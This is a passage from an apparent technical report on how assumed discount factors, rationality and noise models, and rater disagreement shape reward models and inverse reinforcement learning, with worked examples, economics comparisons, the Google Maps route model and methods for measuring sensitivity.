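Raters may also disagree because they want different things, but the Bradley–Terry model has one reward for everybody and treats the disagreement as noise. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that when raters disagree in this way, the model ranks responses by their Borda score. This score, equivalent to the Borda count in voting, is a response's average probability of beating another response from the same pool.

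The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, the derivative of the training loss with respect to r(y) is zero, which requires

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The equation goes back to Zermelo, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to language models.

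Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. B is preferred by 40% against A and 100% against C. Its average of 70% is higher than A's 60%, so the reward model ranks B first. The model's fitted scores imply that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but the actual share is 60%.

B wins only because C is in the pool. If builders draw both responses in each comparison at random from the pool, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 20% of it. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often the language model that wrote the responses produced C. Rewording C in several ways could push it past 20% without adding a new answer. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that near-duplicates can distort Bradley–Terry rewards in this way. Procaccia and colleagues propose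 giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the builder then has to decide what counts as close.

Preparing the data differently can also reverse the ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A then wins both of its comparisons and ranks first. Without this step, the standard loss ranks B first, which is defensible because no rater puts B last and 40% put A last. But a builder who uses the standard loss this way has chosen the compromise over the majority's favourite, perhaps without realising it.

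Real reward models cannot score every response independently, so their rankings can contradict even a unanimous preference among raters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues that, when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the best-fitting weights can score one response below another even if every rater prefers the first. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and fitting the others better can mean getting a unanimous one wrong.

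Pooling also hides differences in how much people care about an outcome. In the running example, the 73.1% rate of waiting could come from two equally common groups, one that waits 99% of the time and one that waits 47.2%. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the prize is worth 9.35 to the first group and 1.48 to the second. The average is 5.41, but a modeller who treats everyone as one person infers 3.34. The system should wait for the first group and take the option worth 2.5 for the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem is general: unless choice probabilities rise linearly with reward differences, populations with different average rewards can produce identical pooled choices.

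Ties raise the same difficulty, because the Bradley–Terry model does not allow for them. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each response, which makes universal indifference look like an even split between people with strong opposite views. According to work that Halpern and colleagues review, collecting two comparisons from each rater instead of one can reveal the mix of views under fairly mild conditions, but the builder has to record which answers came from the same person.

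### Preferences that no single score can fit

Raters who are each consistent can still produce inconsistent preferences when their comparisons are pooled. Suppose equal thirds of the raters rank three responses in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds of each preference as a difference in reward, so the log-odds around this loop must add up to zero. In this example they add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and the model's best fit gives all three responses the same score.

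Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this limit depends on a reward model's representation, the list of numbers that describes each response before the model scores it. They split the model's excess loss, relative to an ideal predictor that knows the true choice probabilities, into two parts. The first, embedding loss, arises when the representation makes different responses look identical. The second, agreement cost, arises when no single score can fit the preferences that remain visible. A richer representation reduces embedding loss but tends to increase agreement cost, because it exposes more loops in the preferences.

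In the loop of X, Y and Z, a representation that separates all three responses has no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057 nats per comparison. If the representation does not distinguish X from Z, the merged response beats Y exactly half the time, which a single score fits perfectly. The agreement cost then falls to zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057 nats, so the total is unchanged.

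Dong and colleagues found both trends in simulated data and in people's preferences among jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. The total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. When a richer representation keeps all the information in a coarser one, it can express every reward the coarser one can, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting the total cannot rise. The rise they saw at larger sizes probably came from limited data or imperfect fitting. The loss from loops is a firmer result, since enlarging the reward model will not remove it. Builders can at least look for loops in their comparisons, whereas a wrong discount factor in the running example produced no detectable sign.

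Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use a single score. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. For the loop of X, Y and Z, it would produce each response equally often. In the earlier example with A, B and C, it would choose A.

### Dropping the logit rule

Assuming the wrong noise distribution harms a ranking less than disagreement among raters does. If all raters share one reward, and their chance of picking the better response rises with the reward difference but doesn't follow a logistic curve, responses with higher rewards still have higher Borda scores. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the responses correctly, but it gets the gaps between their rewards wrong, and these gaps determine how far training shifts the language model.

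Kallus tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that assumes the logit rule and trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Kallus's alternatives learn the curve from the data instead. One alternates between fitting the best increasing curve to the raters' choices and adjusting the policy to suit that curve. Another estimates the curve by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar predicted reward gaps.

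The simulated raters chose a response that was better by d with probability

½σ(4(d − s)) + ½σ(4(d + s)),

as if half of them leaned towards one side of the screen and half towards the other. Kallus generated 1,000 comparisons, trained a small network by each method, and repeated this 1,000 times. When s was 0, which is the logit rule, every method did well. As s rose to 1.5, the policy from DPO earned less and less reward. The averaging method did best at every value of s.

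An s of 1.5 is a big departure from the logit rule. Raters pick a response that is better by 1 unit only 56% of the time, compared with 98% when s is 0. They pick one better by 2 units 94% of the time. The log-odds for these two gaps when s is 1.5 are 0.24 and 2.76, so a method that assumes the logit rule would estimate the 2-unit gap to be more than eleven times the 1-unit gap.

Kallus then repeated the comparison with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. Another reward model's scores served as the true reward, and the same family of curves generated the choices. DPO again fell behind as the curves moved away from the logit rule, but the experiment had only four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively. Neither experiment measured how far real raters depart from the logit rule, so they establish the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size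 in practice.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, guard against a wrong preference model differently, by combining two ways to estimate a new policy's win rate. This is how often raters would prefer its responses to those of the reference policy, which wrote the responses in the training data. One way is to predict the win rate with a preference model. The other is to reweight the raters' actual choices by how much more often the new policy would produce each response. Xu and colleagues start with the model's prediction and add a reweighted average of its errors on the observed comparisons.

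Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and 80% of raters prefer A to B, but the preference model predicts 60%. A policy that always writes A is compared with A half the time, which counts as a tie, and with B the other half. Its true win rate is therefore 65%, while the preference model predicts 55%. The reweighted errors average 10 percentage points, and adding this average to the prediction gives the true win rate.

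Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate if either the preference model or the assumed reference policy is correct, but this guarantee does not hold if both are wrong. For example, a builder who also believed that the reference policy wrote A 80% of the time would get 61%. Builders often know the reference policy because they generated the responses themselves, but many public datasets mix responses from several models.

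Xu and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones, but it still follows the Borda rule. A policy's win rate against the reference policy is the average Borda score of its responses, so the method favours compromises when raters disagree.

### Judging part of a longer task

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that every discount factor γ fits comparisons of single replies equally well, even though different values can make different behaviour optimal. An engineer who uses a reward learned from these comparisons to train an agent over many steps has to choose γ without evidence from the data.

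Long conversations and agent runs bring discounting back, and they add a question about what raters take into account when they see only a segment of a run. Most researchers assume that raters add up the rewards within the segment. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment is

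V(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)],

where V is the value of a state if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while the other has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. Summed reward favours the car that is about to crash, and regret favours the one that escaped.

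In the running example, suppose raters watch only the first five periods, in which one person takes the option worth 1 and another is still waiting for the prize. Raters who look ahead, with γ = 0.95 and r = 3.34, value waiting at 2, so with β = 1 they prefer it 73.1% of the time. A modeller who assumes that raters count only the rewards they see will conclude that five periods of waiting are worth 2 in themselves. A machine trained on that reward would wait even if no prize were coming.

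Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward accounts with a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and most moves lose a small amount. They taught volunteers the rewards as sums of money, then collected 1,812 comparisons of short segments from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to the choice a person actually made was therefore 57% under regret, 54% under summed reward and 50% under guessing. Regret did better, but neither account predicted people's choices closely.

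With about 180 comparisons or more, the regret and summed-reward accounts both always led the van to drive near-optimally. With fewer, regret did so more often. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help summed reward, and without them it produced driving worse than random moves. But they had also excluded volunteers who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred to hit sheep. This may have helped regret, which assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour. That assumption may be much less true of someone reviewing a long programming task.

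Summed reward has another weakness when tasks can end at different times. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour. If the reward is −1 per step, an agent should finish quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the agent should never finish.

In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues ask what happens if people judge by regret but the modeller assumes they judge by summed reward. The modeller then learns each action's advantage, which is its total value minus the value of the best action available. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V, so it can rank courses of action wrongly when the environment or the discount factor changes.

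*SP3O* (2026) falls between the two accounts, assuming that raters picture how the policy they are watching would continue but need not know the best possible behaviour. Builders can also avoid choosing between the accounts by showing raters complete runs from the same starting point. Summed reward and regret then imply the same preferences if actions have predictable results, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs partly for this reason, and accepts that this makes it harder to tell which steps the preference was about.

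### When the judge is an AI model

Developers also train language models on comparisons made by other AI models, and on rewards for results that a program can check, such as code passing its tests. There seem to be no reliable public figures for how much developers of today's leading models rely on each of these or on human comparisons. Rewarding checkable results requires no model of a rater, although somebody still has to decide that passing the tests is what people want.

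With an AI judge, β and the noise assumption describe the judge's errors, which may be far from independent. In Horter and colleagues' larger experiment, a language model judged which of two answers was more biased. They showed it each pair in both orders, because the order can influence the verdict. After some correction, it was right 82% of the time. If its errors were independent, the majority of three verdicts would be right 92% of the time. But the errors clustered by type of bias, and on four of the 29 types the judge was right less than 55% of the time. Asking the same model again would probably help little with those four.

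The trained model showed the same clustering. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, varying β raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

For some types of bias, the uncorrected judge tended to pick the wrong answer, so Horter and colleagues reversed its verdicts. In effect, the judge had a negative β on those questions. They could not have learned this from its verdicts alone, just as one cannot tell from a person's choices alone whether they are pursuing a goal competently or its opposite badly. They could tell only because they had known answers to some questions of each type. A builder who relies on an AI judge needs the same for every kind of question on which the judge's errors might differ.

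## What economists and AI developers report in practice

Economists have partly measured how often their colleagues publish a breakdown point or a table of refits. There is less evidence on reward models, but Google engineers have described one very large deployed model in enough detail to show which assumptions they stated, which they varied and what they reported.

### Where fixed values come from

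Economists who fix a discount factor usually copy it from a related paper, base it on a relevant rate of return or pick a number above 0.9, according to Lau. Some fix several quantities. Igami (2017), for example, fixed the discount factor, the rate at which the cost of innovation changes and the number of firms that might enter the market. Alegre Canton observes that economists rarely use a formal criterion to choose which parameters to fix, and often follow earlier studies or do whatever makes the computation easier.

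Alegre Canton points out that the word "calibrated" is ambiguous. Some economists use it for a parameter they have held fixed, and others for one they have chosen to make the model match the data, which is a kind of estimation. A reader therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the data influenced the value.

If a paper only lists its fixed values, readers also cannot tell which assumptions are safe, such as the scrap value in Alegre Canton's model of firms, and which are dangerous, such as the fixed cost.

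### What economists publish about robustness

There seems to be no published count of how many structural papers report sensitivity matrices, breakdown points or refits. *Transparency in Structural Research* (Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2020) provides the closest figure. It found that 80% of 123 structural articles published in four leading journals between January 2018 and November 2019 explicitly discussed identification.

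Many such discussions are imprecise. Some authors write that a feature of the data "mainly" identifies a parameter, although a parameter is either identified or not. Others show only that the data would identify each parameter if all the others were already known. In the running example, the choices would identify either r or γ if the other were known, but they do not identify the two together.

Better counts exist for ordinary regressions, where researchers worry mainly about omitted variables. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, surveyed the top five economics journals for 2024 and 2025 and found 19 papers that discussed a popular method by Oster (2019), 12 of which applied it numerically. Oster's measure, delta, compares the influence of the omitted variables with that of the included ones. Researchers report how large delta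 would have to be for the omitted variables to account for the whole estimated effect. They usually call the effect robust if this value is above 1, because they take a delta of 1 to mean that the omitted variables matter as much as the included ones.

Diegert and colleagues tested this interpretation by imagining a long list of relevant variables, of which the researcher observes a random half. The observed and missing variables are then equally important on average, so a sound measure should approach 1 as the list grows. Diegert and colleagues prove that delta can approach any number unless the observed variables are also assumed to be unrelated to the missing ones. Some less popular measures do approach 1, including one that they proposed.

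*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) reports that omitted variables can reverse the sign of an effect at a smaller delta than is needed to reduce it to exactly zero. In 29 regressions from 11 papers in leading journals, the breakdown points for a change of sign were much smaller than those for reducing the effect to zero. Without a limit on the size of the bias, the breakdown point for a change of sign never exceeds 1, so no result could clear the usual cutoff. The wide use of a robustness measure is therefore weak evidence that it is sound.

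Researchers also tend to vary their assumptions one at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of the 18 in economics and finance, eight analysed sensitivity by changing one input at a time, and five changed several together. Sixteen of the 18 used clearly nonlinear models, in which the effect of one input can depend on the others.

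In the running example's nine refits, estimates of r range from 2.21 to 5.74 when only γ or only β changes from its central value, and from 1.66 to 8.60 when both change. Changing one assumption at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of assumptions grows. With ten assumptions, all the one-at-a-time changes lie inside a ball that fills only 0.25% of the space of combinations.

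Saltelli and colleagues picked papers that focus on sensitivity or uncertainty, so ordinary papers may well do worse. They think researchers like changing one input at a time partly because the results are easy to interpret. They suspect another reason is that an honest analysis may produce a range too wide to please whoever commissioned the work.

### What a doubtful reader needs

Andrews and colleagues judge a published result by how much it helps readers who reject the researcher's assumptions. Let c be the quantity a reader wants to know and var(c) the reader's uncertainty about it beforehand. They define the transparency of a report, for that reader, as

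[var(c) − E var(c | report)] / [var(c) − E var(c | full data)],

where E is an average over what the data might turn out to be. A score of 1 means that the report is as useful to the reader as the data themselves. A score of 0 means that the reader learns nothing from the report but would have learned something from the data.

Suppose the builder in the running example publishes r = 3.34 and β = 1 but not γ. A reader who believes that γ is 0.90 cannot correct the estimate, because it could come from someone who waits 54%, 73% or 88% of the time, depending on whether the builder assumed a γ of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. The reader's estimate of r would be 3.34, 5.74 or 8.66 respectively. If the builder adds that γ was 0.95, the reader can work out that the person waits 73.1% of the time and calculate an r of 5.74. With plenty of data, stating one more number makes this report fully transparent. In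 a large model, a list of assumptions is not enough, because readers cannot work backwards from the estimate to the data.

A more accurate estimate can be less transparent. If the builder were sure that r could not exceed 3, capping the estimate at 3 would reduce its error, but readers could no longer recover the 73.1%.

When readers disagree about a few known alternatives, Andrews and colleagues recommend publishing a labelled result for each one. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) did this for the American car market, reporting markups under six alternative models. A range alone is less useful, because readers cannot tell which estimate matches their own beliefs. When the alternatives are more numerous or unknown, Andrews and colleagues recommend local measures such as Λ, which they had earlier proposed as an addition to the usual robustness checks.

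They also recommend publishing simple statistics that readers can interpret without the model. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2012) reported how cash grants affected school enrolment at different ages in a trial, then used a model to predict the effect of moving the money from younger to older children. A reader who rejects the model can still learn from the trial results.

Researchers can measure how much an estimate depends on such statistics. In Hendren's (2013) study of long-term care insurance, statistics about people's expectations and their later need for care accounted for 68% of the sampling variation in the main estimate. If a reader trusts the model's link between those statistics and the quantity of interest, the worst-case bias falls, under certain conditions, to √(1 − 0.68), or 57%, of what it would otherwise be.

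Andrews and colleagues suggest that researchers who report a yes-or-no conclusion also show what would have produced the opposite one. Goettler and Gordon (2011) concluded that competition from AMD made Intel innovate less, and gave parameter values at which their model implies the reverse. Without such a demonstration, readers may suspect that the model would have given the same answer whatever the data. If a reader was already 95% sure the model would give that answer, hearing it should change their probability of any claim about c by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5 percentage points. In the running example, with γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the system would have taken the option worth 2.5 if the person had waited less than 65.8% of the time, so its decision does depend on the data.

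Sharing data gives full transparency to readers who can analyse them, and many leading economics journals require it. But developers of reward models may be unable to share their data.

### The Google Maps route model

The largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model that recommends routes in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues trained it on 110 million trips (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023). It has 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. Privacy requirements prevent Barnes and colleagues from releasing the trip data, so readers have to rely on what they report.

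In the model, a state is a road segment and an action is a turn. The cost of each segment depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance and road surface. Barnes and colleagues state that they assume no discounting (γ = 1) and no uncertainty about where a turn leads. Without discounting, a minute's delay at the end of a trip counts as much as one at the start, which is a mild assumption when the average drive takes 13 minutes. The travel times are more of a concern because they come from past traffic. If drivers leave a road because they can see a jam, the learned costs may wrongly suggest that they dislike the road.

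Barnes and colleagues varied the behavioural model more thoroughly. The simplest version assumes that drivers always take the best route. Bayesian IRL assumes Boltzmann-rational drivers, who value each turn as if they will follow the best route afterwards. Maximum-entropy IRL counts every route that could follow the turn. Barnes and colleagues' own method covers the cases in between. It starts with v₀(s), the total reward of the best route from segment s to the destination, and then applies

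vₕ(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, s′) + vₕ₋₁(s′))

H times, where the sum is over the segments s′ that a driver can enter next. This is the smooth Bellman equation with β = γ = 1. H is the planning horizon, the number of steps over which drivers weigh all the possibilities. Setting H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and a very large H gives maximum-entropy IRL.

The horizon can change the inferred reward even when every version fits the data. Suppose the left road at a fork leads to one route and the right road leads to three equally good routes, and drivers split evenly between left and right. Bayesian IRL infers that all four routes are equally good. Maximum-entropy IRL infers that each right-hand route is worse than the left-hand route by log 3, or about 1.1 units, because it predicts that three times as many drivers would go right if all four were equally good.

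Barnes and colleagues tested their models on held-out trips in nine cities. The table shows how often the route recommended using the most flexible form of reward exactly matched the one people took.

| Assumed behaviour | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best route | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Intermediate horizon | 50.3% | 55.6% |

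Allowing for noisy choices added about three percentage points, and the noisy models differed from one another by less than one point. The form of the reward mattered more. Replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with the most flexible reward raised exact matches for driving from 45.5% to 50.3% with an intermediate horizon.

The intermediate horizon's lead over the next-best model has a p-value of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both leads significant and argue that their test is conservative, but neither lead is significant at the usual 5% level.

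Barnes and colleagues found that H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that people consider all routes over the next stretch of road and approximate beyond it. That is plausible, but the advantage of H = 10 may also come partly from easier training. Without discounting, maximum-entropy IRL counts ever longer and more roundabout routes. If every junction offers two ways on, each extra segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by exp(r). The total stays finite only if 2exp(r) is below 1, so the reward r for each segment must be below −log 2, or about −0.69. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when rewards came close to zero.

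Barnes and colleagues also tried softmax temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 (a higher temperature normally means a lower β), but they don't report the results for each. A wrong β may do little harm here, because it mainly rescales the rewards and Google Maps only has to find the highest-reward route. It could still do some harm, because training penalises large adjustments to individual roads, and the effect of that penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Every noisy version kept the logit form, and none introduced discounting.

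The model also treats each trip as a choice among all possible routes, although the trips came from people using navigation, many of whom were presumably following Google's own directions. It may therefore count roads that drivers never considered as roads they rejected. Each region has its own reward model, so tastes can differ between regions, but not between drivers in the same region.

The reported improvements in route quality, 16% for driving and 24% for two-wheelers, are relative increases over an earlier hand-tuned method in how often the recommended route exactly matched the actual one. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. In the same results, the proportion of road segments in either route that appeared in both rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a relative gain of only about 4%.

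A model can also match drivers' routes better without having learned what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error and produced the right route. If someone corrected the map without retraining the model, the model would overvalue that road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect people's true preferences.

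The accuracy figures also do not show how much the recommendations depend on the planning horizon. The intermediate-horizon and maximum-entropy models matched 50.3% and 50.1% of driving trips. With those figures, the two models could have recommended different routes on as few as 0.2% of trips or on more than 99%. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published the markups under each alternative model, so readers could see whether the markups changed. For Google Maps, the corresponding figure would be the share of trips on which a different horizon changes the recommended route.

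## How a reward-model builder could measure and report the dependence

There seems to be no published procedure for measuring how much a reward model depends on its behavioural assumptions. The procedure below combines steps that economists or machine-learning researchers have used or recommended, but nobody appears to have carried out the whole sequence on a deployed reward model.

1. Choose target quantities that correspond to decisions the system will make. Jørgensen likewise tested a study's main conclusion as well as its parameters. For a chatbot, the target could be which of several replies gets the highest score, on a sample of real prompts.
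2. List every assumed parameter and functional form. Besides γ, β and the noise distribution, the list should cover the options people considered, whether all raters share one reward, any penalty on large weights, and the normalisation. van der Laan and colleagues, for example, state theirs as a fixed average reward in each state under a reference policy.
3. Set a range for each assumed number before computing any results. In one example, Alegre Canton takes ranges from priors that other economists had published, leaving out the most extreme 0.5% at each end. Discount factors need wide ranges, because Lau cites estimates that vary greatly between products, and Skalse and Abate cite a literature in which they vary between studies. The builder also has to convert them to the right period, since 0.95 a year is 0.996 a month.
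4. Compute the derivative of each target quantity with respect to each assumed number, letting the fitted reward adjust, as Jørgensen and Lau do.
5. Refit the model at least once, at the end of a range where the derivatives predict the largest change. Jørgensen checked his formulas against refits, and Andrews and colleagues found by refitting that a predicted bias can even have the wrong sign.
6. Find breakdown points for the main decisions. Lau's bisection handles one assumption at a time, and Masten and Poirier's frontier handles the two or three most important ones together.
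7. Run planted-bias tests, as Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues did, to see how much a wrong assumption costs when the true reward is known.
8. Publish the results with the code, as Jørgensen did, and add the simple statistics that Andrews and colleagues recommend for readers who reject the model.

Step 7 can follow the layout in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which takes four values of β, from nearly random to nearly perfect choice, and fits a model under each assumed value to demonstrations generated under each true value. With few demonstrations, the best results came from assuming the demonstrator was less rational than they really were. Slight underestimates of β also generally did less harm than overestimates, which agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' advice.

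The most useful simulated people are those who would have produced the data the builder already has, because the builder cannot use that data to rule them out. In the running example, someone with γ = 0.99 and r = 2.21 waits 73.1% of the time, just like the real person. The builder infers r = 3.34, and the system waits for something worth 2.00 when it could have had 2.5, a regret of 0.50. Someone with γ = 0.90 and r = 5.74 also waits 73.1% of the time, but for them the system is right to wait and the regret is zero.

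### Derivatives for a neural network

Step 4 is easy for a model with a few weights but hard for a large network. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the formula uses the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average log-likelihood. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from about 350 million weights to about 70 billion. Even for the smallest of these, the Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ entries, which would take up 490,000 terabytes at four bytes each.

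Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, get around this by never storing the matrix. They wanted to tune training settings such as penalties on large weights, but β and the rate of random answers enter the training loss in the same way. The builder needs only H⁻¹v, where v is the list of mixed derivatives for one assumption. A program can compute Hv by differentiating the gradient in the direction v, which costs a small multiple of an ordinary gradient. If H is the Hessian of the loss, scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1, repeated products then build up the inverse:

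H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

The result is the predicted change in every weight, apart from its sign and scale. The dot product of this change with the gradient of any score gives the change in that score. A builder with three assumed parameters therefore needs to calculate the weight changes only three times, however many prompts there are. Lorraine and colleagues report that tuning weights and settings together in this way needed only a few times the memory and computation of ordinary training.

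A builder who stops the sum early will underestimate some of the dependence. In a direction with curvature 0.2, the inverse is 5, and ten terms of the sum give 4.5. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse is 1,000, but ten terms give only 10, and reaching 90% of the correct value would take about 2,300 terms. Engineers often also use damping, which adds a small constant to every curvature so that the inverse exists. A constant of 0.01 barely changes the first inverse but cuts the second from 1,000 to 91. A behavioural assumption can change the reward most in these low-curvature directions, because the data carry little information about them. Where the curvature is exactly zero, as it is for potential shaping, damping leaves the weights where training put them.

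Researchers have tested this kind of calculation mainly on influence functions, which use the same formula to predict the effect of giving a training example more or less weight. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that researchers have applied them to language models with 50 billion parameters. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared predictions with the results of retraining on smaller data sets. They used an improved method that takes hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The rank correlation between predictions and results was about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. They found that the low-curvature directions were essential for good predictions.

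*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data. The examples that influence functions picked out were relevant on average, but how many were relevant and in what way varied with the setting. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for β or the rate of random answers. A correlation of 0.5 would be enough to choose which assumption to examine first, but not to replace a refit.

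### What the derivative of a network means

Influence-function estimates differ from retraining results partly because the two measure different things. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that when the Hessian has no inverse, the weights have no unique response to a change. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the mismatch to five causes. Three accounted for most of the mismatch: retraining starts from fresh random weights, damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and engineers usually stop training before the fit is perfect. The errors from linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

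Influence functions in a network therefore estimate how the trained model would respond to a small adjustment that keeps its weights and predictions close to their current values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets its results this way. For a reward model, such a derivative describes how the existing network would change if engineers adjusted it for a slightly different β, rather than what they would have built if they had assumed that β from the start.

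Engineers can answer the second question, for small changes, by differentiating through the whole training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) does this exactly for models with billions of parameters. The method works backwards through training, saving a few states and recomputing the others as needed. For training that takes T steps, the method needs 1 + logₖ(T) training runs, where k controls how many states it saves. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is five runs.

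One backward pass gives the derivatives of one target quantity with respect to any number of continuous settings. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) also uses a forward pass, which gives the change in all the final weights for one change in the inputs. Backward passes suit a builder with many assumptions and few target quantities. For example, if a model has a separate β for each of 500 raters, a single backward pass would give all 500 derivatives of one decision. Forward passes suit the opposite case.

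*MAGIC* (2025) reports that exact derivatives of this kind predict the effect of changing the training data almost perfectly. But the method fixes every random choice in training, so it cannot show whether another seed would give a different answer. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite or otherwise useless, so they had to make the routines smoother. They check smoothness with three training runs at equally spaced settings. A builder could use random-answer rates of 0%, 5% and 10%. If the result changes much more over one step than over the other, the derivative is a poor guide. These three runs are themselves refits, so a builder with only two or three assumptions may not need the derivative.

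### Final layers and refits

Treating most of the network as fixed takes less compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes how a typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of features h, then computes the score as W·h + b. If h is fixed, fitting W to comparisons is an ordinary Bradley–Terry regression on differences in features. With 2,048 features, the Hessian has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 megabytes, so a laptop can invert it.

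In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), a final-layer calculation for a small image classifier took 30 seconds, while the whole-network version took more than two hours and needed heavy damping. The final-layer version was also better at finding the training examples most exposed to privacy attacks. But *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found that a language model's early and middle layers were usually better than its final layer at detecting mislabelled examples.

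For a reward model, the final-layer result leaves out any effect of the assumptions on the features. Changes in the features could offset changes in W, so the full dependence could be smaller than this result. Testing a shared β is of little use here, since changing it only rescales W. The method is more useful for the rate of random answers or for separate values of β.

Refits avoid these approximations, but two reward models can differ even under the same assumptions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for the same responses differed substantially, and by more than a constant offset. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25, which were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Models agreed much less when they were built on language models from different pretraining runs,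 so a builder who starts every refit from the same pretrained model will miss some of this variation.

Suppose the score gap between two replies has a standard deviation of s across seeds, and the builder trains m models under each of two assumptions. The difference between the two average gaps then has a standard error of s√(2/m), or 0.63s with five models under each assumption. To detect a shift of 0.5s at two standard errors, the builder would need 32 models under each assumption. Using the same seeds under both assumptions can reduce the number of models needed.

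| Method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation of the whole network | Hundreds or thousands of Hessian-vector products per assumption | Other solutions that retraining might reach; low-curvature directions, if damped |
| Differentiation through training | A few training runs per target quantity | Large changes in an assumption; variation between seeds |
| Final layer only | Seconds or minutes | Changes in the features |
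| Refits | One training run per assumed value and seed | Values nobody tried; effects smaller than seed variation |

### A one-page report

For the running example, the builder could fit the main results on one page.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Decision | Wait ten periods for the prize instead of taking an option worth 2.5 now |
| Data | The person waited in 731 of 1,000 choices between the prize and an option worth 1 |
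| Assumptions about the person | Exponential discounting with γ = 0.95; logit choices with β = 1; no random answers; no payoff during the wait; the person considers both options |
| Assumption about the system | It discounts by 0.99 per period |
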